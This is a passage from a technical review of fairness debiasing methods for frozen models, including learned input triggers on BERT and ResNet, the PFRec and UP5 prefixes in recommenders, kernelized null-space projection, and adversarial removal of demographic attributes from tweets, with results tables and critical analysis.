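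Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Suppose two groups are equally common, and two people's real features give odds of 9:1 and 1:9 for belonging to group A, or probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A trigger that multiplies the odds of A by 999 raises them to 8,991:1 and 111:1, so the probabilities become 0.9999 and 0.991. The gap between the two people shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.009.

To test the explanation, they gave the triggers to a separate classifier that recognises demographic groups. It classified the text trigger as Christian with a confidence of 0.98. (In Civil Comments, the dataset they used, a comment's group is the one it mentions.) It classified the image triggers as male, but with a confidence of only 0.80 to 0.92. If those confidences are a fair guide to the strength of the evidence, and the groups are again equally common, the same two people would end up with these probabilities:

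| Trigger | Odds | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Weakest image trigger (0.80) | 4:1 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| Strongest image trigger (0.92) | 11.5:1 | 0.990 | 0.561 | 0.429 |
| Text trigger (0.98) | 49:1 | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Worked example | 999:1 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

By this reasoning, the text trigger should remove most of the bias and the image triggers much less, which is roughly what happened in the tests.

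They also prove that as the trigger approaches conclusive evidence for one group, the classifier's output depends only on the features that reflect the label. They assume that these features are independent of the group among people with the same true label, so the result is equalized odds. Demographic parity doesn't follow, because a group with more blond people still gets more "blond" predictions. A trigger trained for parity therefore has to do something beyond what the theorem describes, such as obscuring the evidence about hair colour.

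### Where the explanation may fail

The classifier must never have been trained with the trigger. If every training input had carried it, the trigger would have been equally common in all groups, and a good classifier would treat it as no evidence for any group (a likelihood ratio of 1:1). Retraining the classifier with the trigger attached could therefore undo the debiasing. The network must also respond to the trigger as if it were strong evidence, even though a learned vector matches no word in its training data. The theory assumes this response, and only experiments can show whether a given network has it.

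For the trigger to work, very strong real evidence must also be rare. If a comment's wording favours another group by 999:1, a trigger worth 999:1 only brings the probability to 0.5. A stronger trigger would in theory outweigh such evidence, but the triggers that training found may be too weak for many inputs, because comments often name the group they are about and most photographs of faces show gender clearly.

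The output must also change continuously with the two probabilities, including where one of them reaches 1. Logistic regression on the log-odds violates this condition. The two people in the example differ by ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81 = 4.4 in log-odds, and the trigger adds ln 999 to both, so the difference stays at 4.4. False evidence can mask real evidence only in a network that saturates somewhere. Attention saturates because a token that receives a share a of the attention multiplies other differences by 1 − a. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues also debiased a classifier of census records by adding one constant vector to each record, but that classifier was a two-layer neural network, which can saturate too.

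The model also splits the input into features that reflect the label and features that reflect the group, and assumes that the features within each kind are independent. An appendix covers features that reflect both. These are common in photographs, where a hairstyle can be evidence about both hair colour and gender.

### Results on comments and faces

Guanhua Zhang and colleagues tested the triggers on BERT, which labelled comments as toxic or not, and on ResNet-18, a small image network, which labelled celebrities in the CelebA dataset as blond or not. They compared the triggers with two adversarial methods that change the network's weights. One trained the whole network from scratch on the full training set. The other fine-tuned the already trained network on the separate tuning set used for the triggers, which had 45,180 comments for BERT and 1,627 photographs for ResNet-18. Each method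 has a setting like λ, and varying it produces a curve of accuracy against bias.

On comments, the trigger clearly did better than fine-tuning against the adversary. Five learned vectors lowered the demographic parity score from 0.036 to 0.002, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.7%. For equalized odds, the score fell from 0.054 to 0.011, also at 91.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning reached a parity score of 0.007 at 90.9% accuracy, and 0.000 at 88.8% with more weight on the adversary. But only 11.3% of the comments are toxic, so a program that calls every comment harmless would also have a parity score of 0.000, at 88.7% accuracy. The fine-tuned network was probably calling nearly every comment harmless.

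The instability of adversarial training doesn't fully explain this lead, because the trigger also beat fine-tuning with a penalty that needs no adversary. But part of the trigger's gain may have little to do with the adversary. With λ = 0, which removes the adversary's influence, the parity score still fell to 0.018 on average. That average is unreliable because the score varied between runs by more than the average itself, and because the team chose the best models by their fairness scores.

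On CelebA the differences are smaller. These are the results closest to 93% accuracy, with separate models for the two criteria:

| Method | Accuracy, parity models | Parity score | Accuracy, equalized odds models | Equalized odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.1% | 0.094 | 96.1% | 0.231 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 93.2% | 0.072 | 93.6% | 0.175 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 93.1% | 0.074 | 93.1% | 0.201 |
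| Border trigger | 92.9% | 0.075 | 93.3% | 0.163 |
| Patch trigger | 93.4% | 0.060 | 93.4% | 0.152 |
| Original, a random third of answers replaced by "not blond" | 93.0% | 0.063 | 93.0% | 0.154 |

Guanhua Zhang and colleagues report bias scores on CelebA that are 10.5% and 36.5% lower with the triggers. The size of this advantage depends on which points of the curves one compares. In this table, the patch's scores are 17% and 13% lower than with training from scratch, and 19% and 24% lower than with fine-tuning.

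The last row is a calculation of what would happen if a randomly chosen third of the answers were changed to "not blond". Every group's rate of "blond" predictions would fall by a third, and the bias scores would shrink with it. Accuracy would fall only to 93.0%, because "not blond" is the right answer for 86.7% of the test photographs. This crude procedure does about as well as the patch and better than either way of changing the weights. The triggers do better at milder settings. For example, the border lowered the equalized odds score from 0.231 to 0.171 with no loss of accuracy, which random replacement can't do.

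They also compared the triggers with methods that adjust a classifier's finished predictions, and reported that the triggers consistently did better. This is true for the comment data, but the CelebA results are mixed. One such method, Hardt, Price and Srebro's for equalized odds, reached a parity score of 0.047 (lower is better) at 91.9% accuracy. The patch reached 0.040 at 91.7%, but the border's best score was 0.054 at 91.4%, which is worse on both measures.

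### Less data, other networks and larger triggers

A trigger has few adjustable numbers, so it should need little data. With 1% of the tuning comments, about 450, the text trigger still had a parity score of 0.003 at 91.1% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the same comments left the score at 0.041, slightly worse than the original network's 0.036. The trigger's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on equalized odds, at 0.033 against 0.060. On CelebA, neither method improved parity much with 1% of the tuning data. The border scored 0.087 and fine-tuning 0.089, compared with 0.094 for the original network.

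Triggers also worked on networks other than the one used to train them. In the hardest test, Guanhua Zhang and colleagues trained a trigger on a ResNet-18 that recognised hair colour and attached it to inputs for a ResNet-20 that recognised smiles. It still reduced gender bias, though accuracy fell more than on the original task. The false-evidence theory can explain the transfer, since a pattern that acts as evidence of a male face in one network may do the same in another, whatever the task.

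Larger triggers reduced bias further but also lowered accuracy more. With a single learned vector in front of BERT, the parity score was 0.011 and accuracy was 91.7%. With twenty vectors, the parity score fell to 0.001, but accuracy fell to 89.0%, barely above the accuracy of labeling every comment harmless. On CelebA, widening the border from 10 to 30 pixels lowered the parity score from 0.081 to 0.054 and accuracy from 95.1% to 91.4%.

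All these tests used the networks' gradients, which customers of a commercial service can't obtain. When the team estimated the gradients by querying the network, the trigger still improved fairness but reduced accuracy much more. The method as tested therefore suits someone who has the weights but can't or won't change them.

### An independent test and newer designs

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang and Sun, 2024) compared 13 methods under the same conditions, running each ten times. On CelebA, the two image triggers did worst on equalized odds, measured as the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. That gap was 57.6 percentage points with the border and 55.9 with the patch, compared with 49.5 for adversarial training of the whole network, 12.7 for a method that fine-tunes only the last layer, and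 4.8 for discarding training images until the groups were balanced. The study didn't include an untreated network, so it can't show whether the triggers reduced the gap a little or not at all.

The triggers didn't save time either. Based on the time per epoch that Yang and Sun report, training a border on CelebA took about 2.1 hours and a patch 3.3 hours, while adversarial training of the entire network took 40 minutes, mainly because the triggers needed twice as many epochs and each epoch took longer. Some of this time may be avoidable. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) adapts frozen image networks to new tasks with a single pass through the data, and on CIFAR-100 it beat an earlier method trained for 200 epochs. Further training of the visual prompt could lower the training loss without raising validation accuracy. Those experiments measured accuracy and not bias, so single-pass training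 is untested for fairness triggers.

An engineer can also leave the inputs alone and correct the outputs. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, train a small second model T and add its output to the frozen classifier's score:

f_fair(x) = f(x) + T(x)

T varies with the input, whereas a constant added at this point would shift everyone's score equally. Unlike earlier methods that adjust predictions, T can be used without knowing the person's group. Ţifrea and colleagues found a trade-off similar to that of the fairness trigger, and noted that the form of the trigger matters a great deal. *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) also corrects outputs, but only those whose combined measure of error and group disparity exceeds a threshold.

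Other recent designs act inside the network. *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (2025) adds learned vectors at the input and later layers, with learned connections between the layers. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a small projection on the features of frozen encoders, including CLIP, and keeps only the part of the result that it identifies as fair. On CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, it improved every fairness measure and kept at least 95% of an ordinary classifier's average precision. Unlike a trigger, it requires a new classifier on top of the projected features.

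### Treating everyone as a member of one group

If the false-evidence theory is right, BERT with the trigger scores a comment about Muslims as though it were about Christians, and the hair classifier treats a woman's photograph more like a man's. The use of Christians and men as reference groups would result from gradient descent rather than a person's choice, and each network would apply the standard it had learned for its reference group to everyone.

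This can do harm when the right answer depends on the group. A blood value that is normal for men may indicate illness in women, so a diagnostic network that treats every patient as male would miss some of these cases. An equalized odds adversary would at least penalise a difference in missed cases, because it receives the true diagnoses, but a parity adversary would not. Yang and Sun argue more generally that any method that hides an attribute may also hide features closely connected with it. Hiding race in a photograph, for instance, may distort skin colour, which another task might need.

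The case for the trigger is that it doesn't label anyone as Christian or male in the output, and it applies one standard to everybody, which is close to what many people mean by equal treatment. If the network flags a harmless comment only because it mentions Muslims, the group information was causing errors, and little is lost by obscuring it. The objection to the trigger is stronger for comments like "go back to where you came from", whose toxicity depends on the person addressed. An engineer can check for such errors by comparing each group's error rates before and after adding the trigger, since a single bias score can improve while errors rise in every group.

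### What demographic parity costs on CelebA

Some of the accuracy lost on CelebA was unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ | P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) |

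Under parity, the classifier gives the positive label to the same share r of both groups. If the true share in a group is b, the classifier must mislabel a share of at least |b − r| of its members. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |b₀ − r| + |b₁ − r|, which can't be smaller than |b₀ − b₁|, so at least one group has an error rate of |b₀ − b₁|/2 or more. This proof applies to any classifier, with or without a trigger.

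*ExMap* (2024) lists the number of blond women and men in CelebA. In the training set, 22,880 of 94,509 women (24.2%) and 1,387 of 68,261 men (2.0%) are blond. The difference is smaller in the test set, where 2,480 of 12,247 women (20.2%) and 180 of 7,715 men (2.3%) are blond. If a classifier predicts blond at exactly the same rate for women and men in the test set, its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 17.9 percentage points.

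A classifier achieves exact parity with the fewest errors by making them all on the smaller group, the men. It would label every woman correctly and call 20.2% of the men blond, including about 1,380 who are not, for an overall accuracy of 93.1%. If it instead called only 2.3% of the women blond, it would miss about 2,190 blond women, and its accuracy could not exceed 89.0%.

The triggers only approximated parity, so the bound is looser. By the same argument, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap in predictions. The original network's parity score of 0.094 is about half the 17.9-point gap in the true labels, so the score seems to be the average distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, which is half the gap when there are two groups. At its strongest setting, the patch scored 0.019, a gap of about 3.8 points.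 The two error rates must then add up to at least 14.1 points, which means an overall error of at least 5.5%. The patch's actual error was 11.0%, so the parity criterion accounts for about half of it.

The bound does not apply to equalized odds, because a perfect classifier always satisfies that criterion. A classifier also satisfies it if it recognises 90% of blond people and wrongly labels 2% of the others blond, at the same rates for both genders. On the test set, this classifier would label 19.8% of women and 4.0% of men as blond, a large violation of demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes the same advantage for accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates in each group.

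The triggers could therefore mathematically have reached an equalized odds score near 0 on CelebA, but the lowest was 0.121, at 89.0% accuracy. One likely obstacle is that blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs. A random tuning set of 1,627 would contain about 14 of them, too few for an adversary to learn reliably how the network classifies them.

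## Learned prefixes in recommender models

In a recommender model, learned tokens can go in the same sequence as a person's viewing or shopping history, so they can change that person's embedding, whereas the two tokens in CLIP changed only text queries. Two systems, PFRec and UP5, use learned tokens to hide gender, age and other attributes in user embeddings. Both made several attributes much harder to predict, usually with some loss of recommendation quality. It is less certain how much attribute information they removed.

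### Why a viewing history reveals gender

A recommender learns from records of who chose what. In a simple design, every user and every item has a vector, and training raises the score between a user and the items they chose. Users with similar histories end up with similar vectors. If men and women tend to choose different films, their vectors will differ too, even if the training data doesn't include gender.

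Weak hints about a user's gender add up quickly over a viewing history. Suppose a user has watched 20 films, and men are 1.2 times as likely as women to have watched each one. If the choices are independent and the genders are equally common, the odds that this user is a man are 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, trained attackers to predict users' attributes from the user vectors of a standard recommender model. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings by 6,040 users, the attackers reached an AUC of 0.79 for gender and 0.84 for age, where 0.5 is chance.

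They then placed a small network, called a filter, between each user's vector and the scoring function, and trained it against an adversary. Attackers trained after debiasing reached only 0.53 for gender and 0.56 for age. The hit rate at 5 fell from 64.7% to 63.1% with the gender filter and to 62.7% with the age filter. This is a good result, but it required training the whole recommender along with the filter.

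### What counterfactual fairness requires

Li and colleagues, and the two prefix studies after them, aim at counterfactual fairness. It asks whether a user would get the same recommendations if their gender were different. Write Z for the sensitive attribute, X for the user's features that do not causally depend on it, and L_z for the recommendation list when the attribute is z. A recommender is counterfactually fair if, for every user, every possible list and every other value z′,

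P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z)

Gender may have influenced the viewing history, so the history is not one of the features that the definition holds fixed. The definition compares the list that a woman gets with the list she would have got as a man, based on the films she would then have watched, which nobody can observe.

Li and colleagues replace the comparison with a condition they can test, which is that the user's embedding is independent of the attribute. They conclude that this is enough because the attribute influences the history, the history shapes the embedding, and the embedding determines the list.

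Even if an attacker can't predict gender from the embeddings better than chance, a person's recommendations might still change if their gender were different. Suppose an embedding is a single bit, and half the men and half the women have a 1. The bit doesn't help an attacker guess gender, but every person's bit could still flip if their gender were different, which would change everyone's recommendations. Chance-level accuracy is evidence of something closer to demographic parity, in which men and women as groups get the same distribution of recommendations.

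Demographic parity is a questionable goal for films, since people's tastes differ and a recommender is supposed to follow them. These studies address this by letting users choose. For example, an older person who wants to keep up with what younger people watch could ask the system to ignore age, while everyone else keeps the ordinary recommendations.

### PFRec: tokens that include the user's own attributes

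Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Fairness in Recommendation via Prompts*, built PFRec on SASRec, a transformer that reads a user's past items in order and predicts the next one. They first trained SASRec on all the shopping histories with no fairness goal, then froze it. To debias it, they added three things:

- ten learned tokens at the front of the sequence, shared by all users
- one token for each of the user's own attributes, such as gender and age, placed between the shared tokens and the items
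- adapters, which are small trainable layers, after the attention and feed-forward parts of each SASRec layer

The user's embedding is the vector at the last position of the final layer. An adversary is trained to predict the chosen attributes from it, while an ordinary recommendation loss keeps it useful. The adversarial and recommendation losses have the same weight.

PFRec's attribute tokens require the user's gender as input, even though their purpose is to remove gender information from the user's embedding. SASRec uses masked attention, so the ten shared tokens can't adapt to the user's history, and they add the same directions for everyone. Gender tokens plausibly help because they can add a different direction for each group. If men's embeddings average +0.8 along some gender direction and women's average −0.8, a single shift for everyone would leave the difference unchanged, but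 the token for men can subtract 0.8 and the token for women can add 0.8.

The disadvantage is that users must disclose the attribute they want ignored, or the company must already hold it. A wrong record would also make things worse. In this example, a man recorded as a woman would move from 0.8 to 1.6.

Wu and colleagues tested PFRec on CIKM and AliEC, two sets of clicks from online shops. CIKM has 60,000 users and AliEC nearly 100,000. For the hit rates, they ranked the item each user clicked next against 99 random alternatives. To test for leftover information, they trained attackers with the same structure as the adversary and reported micro-averaged F1, which equals plain accuracy when each user has one label:

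| Attribute removed | Attacker F1, SASRec | Attacker F1, PFRec | Hit rate at 10, SASRec | Hit rate at 10, PFRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIKM, gender | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.632 |
| CIKM, age | 0.449 | 0.266 | 0.709 | 0.638 |
| CIKM, consumption level | 0.190 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.680 |
| AliEC, gender | 0.844 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.706 |
| AliEC, age | 0.431 | 0.277 | 0.750 | 0.704 |

Adversarial debiasing with learned prefixes lowers the hit rate considerably, by 7.7 points for gender on CIKM. But Li and colleagues' filter, which Wu and colleagues adapted to SASRec, did worse in that setting on both attacker F1 (0.798) and hit rate (0.583).

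Even with an F1 of 0.784, the embedding may contain no gender information. An attacker that ignores the embedding and always predicts the larger group is right as often as that group's share of the users. Wu and colleagues don't report the shares, but on CIKM every method that removed gender ended between 0.78 and 0.80. It therefore seems likely that about 78% of the users have the same gender label and that the attackers did little better than always predicting that label.

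The AliEC result for gender is easier to interpret. After PFRec removed gender alone, the attacker still predicted gender better than chance, with an F1 of 0.732. We can infer this because F1 fell to 0.687 when PFRec removed gender and age together. The larger gender group therefore can't make up much more than 69% of the users, or the attacker would have scored higher by always predicting that group.

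### Fine-tuning works too, but needs a model for every combination

Wu and colleagues also trained all of SASRec's weights on the same two losses, and accuracy and fairness were comparable to PFRec's. When Berg and colleagues trained CLIP's weights against an adversary, gender bias rose, but they used no other loss. The SASRec result supports the view that training the weights can work when an ordinary task loss preserves the features.

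The argument for tokens in PFRec is that they save storage. If users may choose among m attributes, there are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty combinations to debias, which is seven for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. Storing a complete model for each soon becomes impractical. PFRec stores a single SASRec, plus a small set of tokens and adapters for each combination. It still has to train every set separately, so the number of training runs grows just as fast.

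A version of PFRec with adapters and no tokens reduced bias compared with the original SASRec, and the full version reduced it further, so PFRec's total reduction can't be attributed to learned tokens alone.

### How UP5 trains its prefixes

*UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) uses learned prefixes without adapters. It starts from P5, a recommender that treats recommendation as text generation. In one task, the input is a sentence containing a user's ID and the IDs of the films that user has watched, and the output is the ID of a film to watch next. In a second task, called direct recommendation, the input gives the user's ID and a list of 100 candidate films but no history.

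P5's input contains no demographic information, and when asked in words for a user's gender, P5 did no better than chance. But a classifier trained on the token embeddings of the user's ID number predicted gender with an AUC of 74.7%. P5 learned from the user's choices during training, so the ID number alone can carry information about gender.

For most of the tests, P5 is built on T5-Base, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. UP5 freezes both and adds a prefix to each. The adversary receives the average of the encoder's output vectors at the tokens for the user's number. With L_rec as the recommendation loss, L_dis as the adversary's loss and λ as the weight of the debiasing, the prefixes minimise

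L = L_rec − λ · L_dis

The training algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each batch of users, hold the adversary fixed and update the prefixes 10 or 20 times on L.
2. After every 20 batches, update the prefixes another 10 or 20 times on L_rec alone, to recover recommendation quality.
3. Then hold the prefixes fixed and update the adversary 10 or 20 times.

UP5 updates the prefixes 20 times for each update of the adversary. Berg and colleagues updated both sides equally often, and Li and colleagues updated the adversary ten times for each update of the recommender. UP5's adversary uses an outdated rule for most of the training, which makes it easier to defeat and increases the risk of overshooting. The mathematical argument that Li and colleagues cite for adversarial debiasing assumes instead that the adversary reaches its best possible performance.

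The decoder prefix protects accuracy because it can adapt the decoder to user embeddings that the encoder prefix has altered. It is trained on the recommendation loss alone, since the adversary receives only the encoder's output, which the decoder prefix can't affect.

However, the decoder can attend to every position in the encoder's output, including the films in the user's history, and not only to the vectors given to the adversary. If those films reveal gender, the decoder can still use that information, and nothing in the training discourages its prefix from doing so. The adversary's failure to predict gender is therefore evidence that the user tokens don't reveal it, but much weaker evidence that the recommendations don't depend on it.

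### What UP5 removed, and what was hardly there

These are the results for recommendation from a history. Hit@1 is the share of users for whom the correct item ranked first among about 100 candidates:

| Attribute removed | AUC, original P5 | AUC, with prefix | Hit@1, original P5 | Hit@1, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 74.7% | 54.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| MovieLens, age | 67.4% | 52.9% | 30.3% | 31.2% |
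| MovieLens, occupation | 56.5% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Insurance, marital status | 76.4% | 50.0% | 84.6% | 80.6% |
| Insurance, age | 56.9% | 51.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Insurance, occupation | 57.9% | 50.8% | 84.6% | 82.6% |

Removing gender information lowered hit@1 on MovieLens by 3.5 points, a loss of about one correct recommendation in nine. Removing age information raised it by 0.9 points. The test holds out one film per user, so this rise amounts to about 54 of the 6,040 users and could be chance. Extra training may also have contributed, since the prefixes learn from the recommendation loss as well. Training a prefix on that loss alone would show how much, but Hua and colleagues tried no adversary weight below 0.1.

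With the larger OpenLlama-3B in place of T5, removing age did lower hit@1, from 33.7% to 32.7%, and removing gender lowered it to 31.7%. OpenLlama-3B has no encoder, so it uses a single prefix.

Hua and colleagues also ran PFRec's method on the same films. Applied to SASRec, it lowered the AUC for gender from 91.9% to 59.7%, and hit@1 fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. UP5 ended with less measured leakage and better recommendations, though P5 had leaked less than SASRec before debiasing.

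Only three attributes in the table are serious tests of debiasing: gender and age on MovieLens, and marital status in the insurance data. For the rest, the classifier was within eight points of chance before debiasing. It predicted gender in the insurance data with an AUC of 50.1%, so there was nothing to remove.

In some cases, Hua and colleagues appear not to have debiased the model at all. For direct recommendation in the insurance data, the figures for UP5 with age or occupation removed are identical to those for the original P5, to two decimal places in every hit rate and AUC. Leaving the model unchanged is sensible when an attribute can't be predicted anyway. But these figures are listed alongside those of other methods as results of the prefix, which makes it look as though the prefix achieved fairness without reducing recommendation quality.

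Li and colleagues count only 21 products in the insurance dataset, so a random ordering would give a top-ten hit rate of 48%. With so few products, a list of 100 wrong alternatives would have to contain repeats.

### Whether the AUC comes from a fresh attacker

Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both trained new attackers after debiasing. Hua and colleagues say that they use the AUC of attribute classification, but not whether they trained new attackers for their main results. If the figures come from the adversary used in training, an AUC near 50% could mean merely that this adversary had not adapted to the latest changes in the model.

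In one experiment, Hua and colleagues trained prefixes to hide marital status from a weaker adversary than a classifier, a learned prompt that makes P5 output the attribute. Afterwards the prompt's AUC was close to 50% at every prefix length, but a classifier could still predict marital status from the same embeddings. They conclude that the classifier is the better adversary to train against. By the same reasoning, when prefixes have been trained to defeat a particular classifier, its failure is weak evidence that they hide the attribute, because a different classifier might still predict it.

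### Longer prefixes

A five-token prefix adds 0.08% to the model's parameters, or roughly 180,000 for T5-Base, which has about 220 million. Five vectors at the input would contain only 3,840 parameters, so the count must include others, such as separate vectors for every layer.

Hua and colleagues tried prefix lengths of 5, 10, 15 and 30 tokens. In general, longer prefixes improved recommendations but left attributes easier to predict. In CLIP, by contrast, each additional token lowered feature quality. The training losses may explain part of the difference, since UP5 repeatedly trains its prefixes on recommendation alone and can use the extra capacity for that task.

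The pattern reversed with the weaker adversary, where the classifier recovered less about marital status when the prefix was longer. The best length therefore seems to depend on the adversary. As expected, larger values of the weight λ gave more fairness and worse recommendations.

### Mixing prefixes for several attributes

UP5 avoids PFRec's need for a separate training run for every combination of attributes. Hua and colleagues train one prefix per attribute, then train a single attention layer, called the prompt mixture, to merge any selection of them. Attention accepts inputs of any length, so the same layer can merge two prefixes or four. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random set K of attributes and minimises

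L_rec − Σ over k in K of λₖ · L_dis,k

where each attribute k has its own adversary and weight. A user who wants the system to ignore gender and age then gets the merged prefix for those two.

On MovieLens, the mixture kept the average AUC between 50% and 54% for every combination of attributes, but the hit rates are harder to explain. In direct recommendation, the original P5 had a hit@1 of 20.6%. Removing gender and age lowered it to 16.3%, but removing gender, age and occupation lowered it only to 20.2%. Hiding a third attribute shouldn't improve recommendations, so the almost four-point difference probably comes from training. Hua and colleagues don't report how much hit@1 varies across repeated runs. If training can change it by this much, the 3.5-point drop from removing gender is also uncertain.

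The tests with OpenLlama provide little evidence about larger combinations, because the only real mixture combined two attributes. The hit rates for gender, age and occupation together are identical to those for gender and age, and the rates for gender and occupation are identical to those for gender alone. Prediction of occupation was at chance from the start, so it seems that no occupation prefix was used. In the insurance data, every combination that includes marital status has the same hit rates as marital status alone.

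### A projection in place of the adversary

Cui, Wang and Ning proposed a method without an adversary in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (March 2026). They object that adversarial training is unstable and adds many trainable parameters, although the second objection hardly applies to a five-token prefix.

Their method builds on iterative null-space projection. An engineer trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict gender from an embedding h. The probe's weight vector w is a direction along which gender is visible, and the projection removes that direction:

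h* = h − w (w · h) / ‖w‖²

The engineer then trains another probe on what is left and repeats the process until the probes fail. With the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, a single formula removes all the directions at once:

P = I − Wᵀ(W Wᵀ)⁻¹ W

A linear probe misses information that only a curved boundary can separate, so Cui and colleagues add 4,096 features to the embedding before they train the probes. Each feature is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. This "kernelized" part of the method lets a linear probe on the longer vector find non-linear patterns in the original embedding.

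The recommender takes an embedding of the original length, so Cui and colleagues keep only the part of P that acts on the original coordinates. This part is generally not a true projection, although they state that it is. If a single probe's weight vector has length 1, with a share s of its squared length on the original coordinates and the rest on the cosine features, the reduced matrix multiplies the corresponding direction in the embedding by 1 − s. A tenth of the signal remains when s is 0.9, and half remains when s is 0.5. This makes gender harder to read, but an attacker can recover it by scaling the direction back up.

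To handle several attributes, the method inserts adapters into a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. One gate controls how strongly each attribute's projection is applied, and a second gate adds small trained updates to restore recommendation quality. All trainable parts learn from the recommendation loss alone. After each pass through the data, a probe measures the remaining leakage, and the algorithm computes new projections if the leakage is too high.

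Cui and colleagues measured the final leakage with a new two-layer network trained on the finished embeddings. They report the average distance of its AUC from 50%, in percentage points. The table sets their results for MovieLens histories next to UP5's, before and after debiasing:

| Attribute removed | UP5, hit@1 | UP5, distance from chance | Projection, hit@1 | Projection, distance from chance |
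|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30.3% to 26.8% | 24.7 to 4.2 | 58.0% to 39.7% | 21.9 to 0.9 |
| Age | 30.3% to 31.2% | 17.4 to 2.9 | 58.0% to 38.2% | 19.1 to 0.6 |
| Occupation | 30.3% to 31.7% | 6.5 to 0.0 | 58.0% to 38.6% | 12.4 to 1.7 |
| All three | not reported | not reported | 58.0% to 56.1% | 17.8 to 0.2 |

Before any debiasing, Cui and colleagues' recommender was almost twice as accurate as the one in Hua and colleagues' paper, from which they took UP5's figures. The higher hit rates they present as an advantage of their method therefore can't be attributed to the method alone. When gender was removed, the projection lost about a third of its recommender's original correct first choices, while UP5 lost about a ninth. The projection did leave less measurable leakage, and its leakage was measured with an attacker known to be newly trained.

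Removing all three attributes lowered hit@1 by only 2 points, whereas removing any one of them lowered it by 18 to 20. The design of the first gate could partly explain this. Its weights must add up to 1, so a single attribute gets its full projection, while three attributes get a third each if the gate treats them equally. If the attributes occupy separate directions, two thirds of each signal would remain. That would preserve the recommendations, but it should also leave far more leakage than the reported 0.2 points. The repair adapters may account for some of the difference. Cui and colleagues did not test the adapters or the projections alone, so the cause is unclear.

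On the insurance data, they tested only direct recommendation because they consider the timestamps too unreliable to establish the order of purchases. This objection also applies to UP5's results from insurance histories. For direct recommendation, removing marital status reduced the distance from chance from 11.2 to 1.3 points with the projection and from 19.3 to 2.2 points with UP5. Hit@1 fell from 57.7% to 54.2% with the projection and from 82.5% to 81.0% with UP5.

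## Recovering the attribute after the adversary has failed

When an adversary's accuracy falls to chance, either the attribute is gone or that adversary can no longer detect it. A tester can check which by freezing the debiased model and training a new attacker on its output. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which used tweets, the attacker did clearly better than chance in every setting where the adversary had failed.

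### Tweets that still revealed race, gender and age

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used two collections of tweets. One had 166,000 training tweets with race labels that an earlier study estimated from the users' locations and words. In practice, the labels separate African-American English from Standard American English. The other had 160,000 training tweets by 436 people of known gender and age group. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing was right 50% of the time.

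Their encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and outputs a single vector at the end. It was not frozen, so adversarial training could change all of its weights. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker of the same design on embeddings of the same tweets:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy |
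|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

The adversary ended near 50% in all four settings (49.0% in the first). Its failure was especially misleading for gender, where adversarial training had removed only 1.6 of the attacker's 10.1 points above chance.

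Elazar and Goldberg showed that attackers could recover the attribute even from the encoder's own training tweets, not only from new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of those training tweets and tested them on the rest, where accuracy was between 58% and 64%. In the sentiment model, the attacker for race also reached 59.7% on tweets not used in adversarial training.

*Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, a follow-up by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, disputes how far this result extends. They found that the attacker for the mention task generalised poorly to new tweets from the same source and to other kinds of text. Poor generalisation seems especially plausible for gender and age, because with about 370 tweets per person, an attacker can learn what particular people write about instead of how men and women write. But the adversary had the same tweets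 and the same design as the attacker and still missed those patterns, so its failure was a poor guide to what the embeddings contained, even if some of the leakage was peculiar to the sample.

### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in several ways. The table gives the attacker's distance from 50% in percentage points, using the best result where they tried several settings:

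| Adversary in training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Larger, best of five sizes | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Different weight in the loss, best of five | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five adversaries at once | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

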